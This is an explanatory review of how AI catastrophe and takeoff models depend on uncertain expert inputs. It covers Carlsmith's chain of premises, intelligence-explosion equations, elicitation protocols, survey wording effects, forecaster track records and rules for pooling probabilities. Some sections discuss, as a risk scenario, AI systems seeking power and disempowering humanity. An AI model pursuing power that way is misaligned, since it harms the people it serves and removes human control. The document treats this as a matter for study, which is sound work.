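# Robustness of AI risk and takeoff models to uncertain expert inputs

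## AI risk models, takeoff models and what makes a conclusion robust

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often put their reasoning into a model, which calculates an answer from explicit assumptions, most with a number attached. Depending on the model, the answer is a probability that AI causes a catastrophe by a certain year, a date at which machines overtake human researchers, or a yes or no on whether AI progress will become self-reinforcing. Regulators have begun to ask for such models. A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act commits developers of the most advanced systems to modelling large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

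A catastrophe model breaks a path to disaster into steps and multiplies their probabilities. A takeoff model is a set of growth equations in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Both need numbers that nobody has measured directly, so people estimate them by judgement, and their estimates differ, sometimes by a factor of ten. How much a reader can conclude from such a model therefore depends on how much of its output would still hold with other reasonable numbers or in another reasonable model.

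### A chain of probabilities: Carlsmith's six premises

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both building scenarios (causal paths from a source of danger to a harm) and estimating how likely and how harmful they are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, works through one such path in detail.

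The path concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (scientific research, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith split the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

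| Premise, given all those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
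| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The last entry is the model's answer, about 5 per cent. The multiplication itself is safe. The chance that six things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on down, and nobody has to assume that the steps are independent. The burden falls on whoever supplies the numbers, because each number belongs to a world in which everything above it has already come true. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the fifth premise, for instance, is not his probability that AI disempowers humanity. It is his probability that this happens once AI systems have already done damage on the scale of six Hurricane Katrinas. (Whether people can really imagine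 their way into such a world is one of several objections to splitting an argument into many premises.)

Carlsmith calls the estimate "highly-unstable". It is also a lower bound on his own terms, since a catastrophe of this type could happen without all six premises holding. For example, a laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he added a note putting his estimate above 10 per cent. Modest changes to the premises are enough to double the original estimate. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh (65 to 74 per cent, 80 to 91, 40 to 46, and so on) brings the product to 10 per cent.

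### A feedback loop: takeoff models

A takeoff model describes a process that feeds back on itself, whereas Carlsmith's model describes a sequence of distinct events. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include academics and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describes this feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

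Four frictions, however, slow AI progress. First, easy discoveries run out, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Second, experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Third, some tasks may be hard to automate. Fourth, some steps simply take time, such as a training run for a leading model, which can last three months or more.

The modeller turns the push and some or all of the frictions into equations. One equation calculates the pace of progress from research effort and the current level of technology, and another makes research effort depend on the technology. The modeller then enters growth rates and the strength of each friction, and either runs the equations forward to get dates or works out whether progress keeps accelerating. If it keeps accelerating through better software alone, while hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed, the result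 is a software intelligence explosion. In the simplest model, this happens if and only if a single number, the returns to software research, exceeds one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the loop into two channels. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans eventually limit progress, whereas if only capability improves, the same stock of computers spreads over more tasks and the automated workforce never grows. An explosion therefore needs both channels to improve fast enough, and the slower one limits its speed.

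### Why the inputs are judgements

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against historical records, the way an insurer can check a flood model. No such catastrophe has occurred, and the models are meant to help avoid one.

Tests of AI systems only partly fill this gap. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score, can show that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it, against what defences or with what damage. A catastrophe model needs those quantities. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. Modellers therefore turn to expert elicitation, a procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts where data are lacking. Jackson and colleagues regard the growing reliance on it as partly a way to compensate for poor evaluations. Carlsmith based his 65 per cent estimate for the first premise on a personal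 forecast of AI progress, which drew on colleagues' investigations and expert opinion.

Takeoff models are more empirical up to a point, since they draw on staff counts, prices and measured test results, but the modeller still has to make choices at almost every step. For example, the evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of task that the best AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days counting only from 2023. Tadepalli uses the faster figure, on the ground that the later period better matches the time in which AI has worked on research tasks. That is a reasonable ground, but the choice makes one of the model's six inputs about 50% larger than the longer record would.

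The evidence on returns to research has deeper problems. Chan and colleagues point out that one prominent set of estimates measures research labour by the number of people publishing papers in a field, which is inaccurate if neighbouring fields contributed and grew at a different rate. Past software progress also happened while computing power was growing fast, so the estimates may credit software with gains that depended on hardware. That error would make an explosion look more likely than it is. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which has the opposite effect.

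### Randomness, parameters, structure and plain error

Nuclear engineers have classified these kinds of uncertainty for decades, and their terms apply fairly well here. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separates randomness in the world from gaps in knowledge. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is the reactor engineer's version of a catastrophe model.) Study can shrink the gaps in knowledge, but even an engineer who understood the plant perfectly would not know which pump will fail tonight, because pumps fail at random.

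Most of the uncertainty about AI is of the second sort. Touzet and colleagues trace it to the lack of historical data and to systems whose inner workings even their developers cannot fully explain. Some randomness remains, such as whether an early accident is alarming enough to provoke a response. But how hard it is to build a powerful system that does not seek power is mostly a fact that nobody knows yet, and Carlsmith's 40 per cent expresses his uncertainty about it.

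Models are subject to two kinds of uncertainty that call for different treatment. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values for a model's inputs, such as whether a premise is 40 or 60 per cent likely. Structural uncertainty means not knowing which steps, equations or dependencies the model should have. Drouin and colleagues concede that there is no precise line between the two, since changing a value can amount to slightly changing the model. In practice, analysts usually give an uncertain parameter a probability distribution, and test an uncertain structure by swapping in a different assumption to see how the results change.

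Computing power for experiments is an example of the structural kind. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) study a model in which research needs both labour and computing power. The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above one, a software-only explosion looks at least possible. If it is below one, a shortage of computing power caps useful research effort however many automated researchers there are, and an explosion can happen only under conditions so favourable that a constant number of human researchers would have set it off anyway. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs automated researchers but, as its author acknowledges, leaves out the computing power that their experiments use, so no setting of its six inputs can reproduce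 this bottleneck.

That leaves plain error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the arithmetic. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the probability that a reader wants is

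P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a fatal flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted.

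The correction is much smaller for an estimate the size of Carlsmith's. If his argument has a one in ten chance of being unsound, and the risk of catastrophe in that case is 20 per cent, his 5 per cent becomes 6.5 per cent. If the risk in that case is 2 per cent, his estimate falls to 4.7 per cent. The correction can therefore raise or lower his estimate, whereas practically any allowance for error raises a one-in-a-billion estimate. A yes-or-no answer based on an estimate close to the threshold is more sensitive to error. Tadepalli's central estimate for the efficiency channel is 1.07, and an explosion requires more than 1, so a 7 per cent error in a single growth rate would reverse the answer.

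### Robust with respect to what?

A conclusion (a number, a ranking, a yes or no, or a choice) is robust if it stays the same across all the inputs and model structures one considers plausible. Robustness in this sense is a property of a conclusion, not of a model. Similarly, in the nuclear guidance, Drouin and colleagues call a source of model uncertainty "key" when a credible alternative could change the decision at hand, so an uncertainty may be key for one decision and irrelevant to another.

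Whether a conclusion is robust depends on how it is worded. When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end values for his six premises, their product ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate alone varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had in mind at the time. The conclusion that the risk is at least about 1 per cent is therefore robust, provided that his low-end values are the lowest anyone should take seriously, but the conclusion that the risk is 5 per cent is not. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over which values to take seriously, and a modeller can make any conclusion look robust by choosing a narrow enough range.

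Even when a model's main conclusion is unstable, its result for which input matters most can be much steadier. Tadepalli ran the takeoff model 200,000 times on randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation), and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the draws, which is about as unstable as a yes-or-no outcome can be. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs were drawn from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome, against 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. The next most important input accounts for 11 per cent, so modest changes to the ranges probably would not alter the order, though large ones could. The ranking partly reflects how much the published sources disagree, since the range for efficiency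 progress spans nearly a factor of five and the range for growth in research staff less than a factor of two.

Tadepalli also uses "more robust" for the finding that efficiency, not capability, is the likely bottleneck, which held in 80 per cent of draws. This finding is steadier than the 49 per cent result, but it is still not robust under the strict definition, because it failed in one draw in five.

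Whether a choice is robust depends on costs as well as probabilities. For example, a safeguard might cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever that risk is. If it costs 0.05 per cent of what the catastrophe would destroy, then, counting only expected losses, it is worth buying at any risk above 0.5 per cent, which includes Carlsmith's whole range of 1 to 40 per cent. If it costs ten times as much, the break-even risk is 5 per cent, which falls inside that range, so the right choice depends on the risk estimate used.

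Comparisons between safeguards can hold up even when two models give quite different totals. Jackson and colleagues describe models that differ widely on expected annual damage but rank the same interventions in the same order, which they count as a good sign. That sign is weaker when the models share assumptions, because they can then all be wrong in the same way. For example, Tadepalli notes that most earlier work on the software intelligence explosion used one benchmark growth equation, in which a large enough crowd of first-year students does better AI research than one outstanding researcher.

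## How experts' probabilities are elicited, and how far they can be trusted

People who are simply asked for a probability tend to answer quickly, and two experts may give different numbers only because they understood the question differently. Formal elicitation procedures reduce these problems, but they cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. That lack of knowledge is most of the difficulty in estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

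### The IDEA protocol

Some AI risk modellers have adopted the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which came into use in ecology and biosecurity. The research organisation SaferAI uses it to model AI-assisted cyberattacks (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). IDEA modifies Delphi, an older technique in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

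Suppose a modeller wants to know what percentage of attempts at a certain type of cyberattack succeed. Under the protocol, for which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, provide instructions, the work goes like this:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and then gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. The extremes come first so that experts do not settle on one figure and then add a token margin to it.
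2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts discuss their evidence and what the words in the question mean.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The modeller aggregates the second set mathematically.

IDEA does not require experts to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used it to rank emerging issues in biotechnology, sought a shared understanding of terms but not consensus, and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

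The fourth number, the expert's confidence in the range, allows the modeller to compare ranges from different experts. One expert may be 60 per cent sure of a range and another 90 per cent sure, so the modeller rescales all the ranges to a common level, often 80 per cent, by assuming that a range widens in proportion to confidence. For example, an expert might give a lowest value of 10 per cent, a highest of 60 per cent and a best guess of 30 per cent, with 60 per cent confidence. The modeller multiplies the distances from the best guess, 20 and 30 points, by 80/60, which gives a range of about 3 to 70 per cent. This method is rough and can produce impossible values. If the expert had been only 50 per cent confident, the lower end would have been minus 2 per cent, and the modeller would have had to cut it off at zero.

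The final step, combining the experts' answers, can be done in at least two ways. The protocol recommends averaging their lowest, best and highest values separately. The alternative is to fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and pool the distributions. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* notes mixed evidence on whether averaging performs as well. Murray and colleagues fit distributions, and they also explore using language models as extra estimators, since few people are expert in both AI and a given type of harm.

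The IDEA protocol seems to help. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested it on questions about natural resource management. Pooled group estimates almost always beat individual ones, and discussion removed ambiguities and improved the estimates further. However, the experts had relevant experience to draw on for those questions, which nobody has for an AI takeover.

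### Calibration and Cooke's classical model

An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time, and if their 80 per cent ranges contain the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Someone who knows little can still be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, but such ranges are of limited use.

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method, known as the classical model, that rewards both qualities. The analyst mixes in "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to 20 seed questions should be split among the bins roughly 1, 9, 9 and 1.

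| Bin | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Expert B is overconfident, since half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have caught nine in ten. To score this, Cooke's method compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p:

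D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). Expert A has D = 0.9 and a score of about 0.83. Expert B has D = 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001.

A second score, for information, rises as the expert's ranges get narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. A's and B's calibration scores differ by a factor of several thousand, while information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor. B therefore has almost no influence on the result, even though B's ranges may well be narrower than A's.

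The method depends on seed questions that test the same skill as the real ones. An analyst can probably write some for a cyberattack model, for example about last year's incidents. It is much harder to write one for the probability that power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts as an obstacle to AI risk models. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes to calibrate against.

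Small probabilities are even harder to check against outcomes. Suppose an expert gives 5 per cent to each of 20 unrelated disasters and none of them happens. The chance of that was 36 per cent if the true probability of each was 5 per cent, and 82 per cent if it was 1 per cent. The result is only a little more than twice as likely under the lower figure, so even 20 resolved questions would do little to show whether an expert who says 5 per cent is more accurate than one who says 1 per cent.

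### How wording moves the answers

Large surveys usually skip the discussion round, so respondents interpret the question on their own. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers published in full, shows how much that can matter. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues.

Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 2116. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. The date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so its date should be about the same or earlier.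 The 2016 and 2022 surveys had gaps of more than 60 years in the same direction.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Another is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Neither difference seems big enough to explain a 69-year gap. A modeller who uses "the expert date for full automation" as an input still has to pick one of these numbers.

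The format of a question also affects the answers, even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of success. The other half gave a probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the question about tasks, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps need judgement.

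Respondents answered one of three similar questions about extinction. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers, which pull up the mean but not the median. Both figures describe the same 1,321 answers, but using one instead of the other would change a model's result by a factor of about three.

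A narrower question covered only catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI. This is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than that of the broad question, yet the median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broad question. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because different people answered the two questions and the share giving at least 10 per cent rose only from 47 to 51 per cent, which could be partly chance. But many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumped from 5 to 10 per cent when that share passed one half. Since the median can double when four people in a hundred answer differently, it is a poor choice for a precise model input.

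In another question, all respondents divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5 per cent, but the mean was only 9 per cent. Having to assign probability to the other four outcomes may have lowered the highest answers. At least across these wordings, the median stays at about 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean depends on how the question is worded.

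AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports one result from over 1,000 respondents, on mathematics, which is discussed in the track record below. A more recent survey, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35 per cent preferred somewhat or much slower progress. The questions differ, so the change in opinion may be smaller or larger than those figures suggest. Risk models also can't use these preferences about speed as probabilities.

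### A catastrophe far short of extinction

The word "catastrophic" covers a wide range of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. For each of 24 types of AI risk, the experts divided their probability for the next five years among five levels of severity. For 18 of the 24, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10 per cent if organisations and governments carried on as they were. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest for severity, with a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

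These numbers include harms far short of extinction, so they aren't comparable with a 5 per cent chance of extinction, even though they look much more alarming. The top level of harm began at thresholds such as one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. One million deaths is roughly one person in 8,000 worldwide. The financial threshold is a tenth of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Using the Delphi figures in a model of extinction would overstate the risk, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

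A reader also can't add up the probabilities of the 24 risks, because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues note, for example, that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent, with 18 at 10 per cent and the rest at 5, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 89 per cent. If they overlapped almost completely, it could be not much above 21.5 per cent.

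Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line. So the count of 18 is probably fragile. The broad ordering may be less so, because a change to the scale would tend to shift all the risks together. But experts may have had different harms in mind for different risks, which would make the ordering less reliable too. The scale puts $100 billion of damage at the same level as a lasting dictatorship, though the damage is not obviously as bad.

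### The choice of panel

Estimates depend on who is asked as much as on the question. Kestin and Soares put a version of the broad extinction question to the audience of a public event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. The median for AI researchers in 2023 was 5 per cent. The result is weak evidence about AI, because the question told the audience to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and people who attend such a talk are not a random sample. But it does show that an hour of argument, whether one-sided or even two-sided, can change a panel's estimates a lot.

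Forecasters chosen more carefully still disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast long-term dangers and tried to persuade one another. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, and 89 were experts in a relevant field. After months of argument, the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent, as Grace and colleagues report.

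One case shows how such differences affect a model. In 2023 the research group Epoch AI published its Direct Approach model, which estimates the computation needed to train a transformative AI system and then projects when spending and better algorithms will make that training feasible. "Transformative" meant that world output grows by more than 15 per cent in a year. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced three of the model's inputs with numbers derived from the tournament.

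| | Epoch's inputs | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (powers of ten a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Annual growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Median arrival year | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Chance by 2070, from the model | 76% | 65% | 53% |
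| Chance by 2070, asked directly | not asked | 16% | 3.75% |

Changing the panel moved the median by 29 years. Different estimates of spending growth were the biggest cause, closely followed by different estimates of algorithmic progress. Even at the bottom of Epoch's range, spending grows from $60 million to about $1.1 billion in ten years, while at the top of the superforecasters' range it grows from $35 million to only about $100 million. The difference is partly because the superforecasters' tournament closed in October 2022 and Epoch used later research.

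The last two rows of the table are more troubling because the superforecasters' own inputs, put through the model, give a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their direct answer was 3.75 per cent. Anyone who accepts both the inputs and the model has to accept 53 per cent. So the superforecasters either doubted the model's structure (perhaps they thought that enough computation would not lead to explosive economic growth) or had never worked out what their beliefs about spending and algorithms implied. The data don't show which. In either case, a modeller who runs the model on experts' inputs would be wrong to call the output "the experts' view".

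### The record so far

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, on AI and other subjects, that resolved by mid-2025. It finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks. Experts had given 21.4 per cent to the result on MATH (competition mathematics), 25 per cent to the one on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 43.5 per cent to the one on QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters were further off, at 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. Faster progress in language models would raise all three scores at once,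 so these misses are closer to one mistake than to three.

Todd's October 2026 scoring of forecasts covers the period after this and gives similar results. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July.

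The most striking error is in the 2024 wave of the researcher survey. The median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Some forecasts were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median one-year forecast was close on two benchmarks, FrontierMath (40 per cent forecast, 40.7 per cent achieved) and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet. The evidence therefore suggests that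 experts underestimated how fast capabilities would grow, mostly over horizons longer than a year, and were better at forecasting the effects on the wider economy.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

A large panel would seem to be some protection against mistakes like these, since individual errors partly cancel out in an average. But averaging does nothing about an error that everyone makes. Write each expert's estimate as

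estimate = truth + shared error + individual error.

Suppose 100 experts forecast a date. Their individual errors are independent and typically 15 years, but all their forecasts are also 10 years too late because they rely on the same outdated trend. Averaging the forecasts reduces the independent error to about 15/√100 = 1.5 years but leaves the shared 10-year error unchanged. The spread of the forecasts doesn't reveal this shared error, because adding 10 years to every forecast doesn't change the differences between them. An analyst who looked only at the spread would therefore report that the average was accurate to within about three years, when it was actually about 10 years too late.

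If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of unlimited size is no more accurate than about three independent experts (1/0.3). Recruiting another thousand people who read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks would therefore improve accuracy very little.

Grace and colleagues similarly note that the confidence interval around their combined forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people took part, not because they agreed more. The forecast itself moved 13 years earlier in little over a year, after the respondents had all seen the same news, including the launch of ChatGPT.

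Elicitation procedures offer limited help against biases that experts share. Discussion can spread a persuasive mistake through a panel just as well as it spreads good evidence. Anonymous second answers guard against peer pressure, but not against a bad argument that everyone finds convincing. Cooke's weights can expose a shared bias if the seed questions happen to touch it, since every expert will then score poorly and the analyst will at least have a warning. A panel of people with different training and sources of information probably helps more. Otherwise, the analyst can only test for a shared bias by waiting for outcomes.

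Forecasts of AI capabilities can now be checked against outcomes, and a modeller could reasonably correct for the bias by moving experts' dates earlier. In Carlsmith's model, this correction bears most directly on the first premise, that building powerful AI systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070. Raising that premise's probability from 65 to 100 per cent raises the estimated probability of catastrophe only from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. Faster progress might also leave less time to make such systems safe, which would raise the probabilities of some later premises, but there is no forecasting record yet from which to estimate by how much.

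## Averaging the probabilities of experts who disagree

A modeller usually needs to combine several experts' probabilities for an event into a single input. If three experts say 1, 10 and 50 per cent, the common averaging rules give results from 8 to 20 per cent, so the choice of rule can more than double the input.

### Four averaging rules

Write p₁, …, pₙ for the probabilities that n experts give.

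- The linear pool is the ordinary average, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. A modeller who trusts some experts more can use w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ instead, with weights that add up to 1.
- The median is the middle value, or the point halfway between the two middle values if n is even.
- The geometric mean of probabilities is (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).
- For the geometric mean of odds, the modeller converts each probability to odds, o = p/(1 − p), calculates O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and converts back with O/(1 + O).

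For the three experts above, the linear pool is 20.3 per cent, the median 10, the geometric mean of probabilities 7.9 and the geometric mean of odds 9.4.

A defect of the geometric mean of probabilities is that its results for an event happening and not happening need not add up to 100 per cent. For the same experts, it gives 7.9 per cent that the event happens and 76.4 per cent that it does not (from probabilities of 99, 90 and 50 per cent), a total of only 84.3 per cent. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, therefore rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. For a yes-or-no question, this gives exactly the same probability as the geometric mean of odds, which here is 7.9/84.3, or 9.4 per cent.

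### The two-coin case

Suppose a fair coin selects one of two other coins, one of which lands heads 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent, and the selected coin is then flipped. If this whole procedure is repeated many times, about half the flips land heads. The linear pool also gives 50 per cent. The geometric mean of probabilities gives √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 9.9 per cent, for both heads and tails, so the two probabilities don't sum to 100 per cent. The geometric mean of odds gives 50 per cent, because the geometric mean of 99 and 1/99 is 1, which means even odds.

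But the geometric mean of odds is right here only because the two coins are equally biased in opposite directions. If the first coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time instead, the true frequency of heads is 45.5 per cent. The linear pool still gives the right answer, but the geometric mean of odds gives 23.2 per cent, and anyone who accepted bets at those odds would steadily lose money.

| Two opinions | Linear pool | Geometric mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
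|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 9.9% | 50% |
| 90% and 1% | 45.5% | 9.5% | 23.2% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.00% | 1.04% |
| 10% and 0.01% | 5.005% | 0.32% | 0.33% |
| 3% and 0.38% | 1.69% | 1.07% | 1.07% |

When two experts both give small probabilities, the linear pool depends mostly on the higher one. Cutting the lower probability from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent hardly changes the linear pool, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by a factor of about three. The median of two probabilities is the same as their linear pool. In a larger panel, making the highest or lowest probability more extreme doesn't change the median.

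The last row uses the median forecasts of extinction from AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds differ by a factor of about 1.6 for these forecasts.

### Updating before or after averaging

Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent probability and another gives it 50 per cent. Both then learn of a warning sign that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by nine, so the first moves to 50 per cent and the second to 90 per cent. The equally weighted linear pool of their new probabilities is 70 per cent. If the modeller had instead averaged the old probabilities (30 per cent) and then updated the average, the answer would have been 79 per cent.

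The geometric mean of odds gives 75 per cent in either order, because multiplying every expert's odds by nine also multiplies their geometric mean by nine. Statisticians call such a rule externally Bayesian. On a yes-or-no question, the median also has this property if the panel has an odd number of members, since multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that without this property, someone who controls when evidence comes out could steer the panel's answer. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective probability of causing one was high enough. Under the linear pool, the verdict could depend on whether the members' probabilities were averaged before or after they were updated on the evidence.

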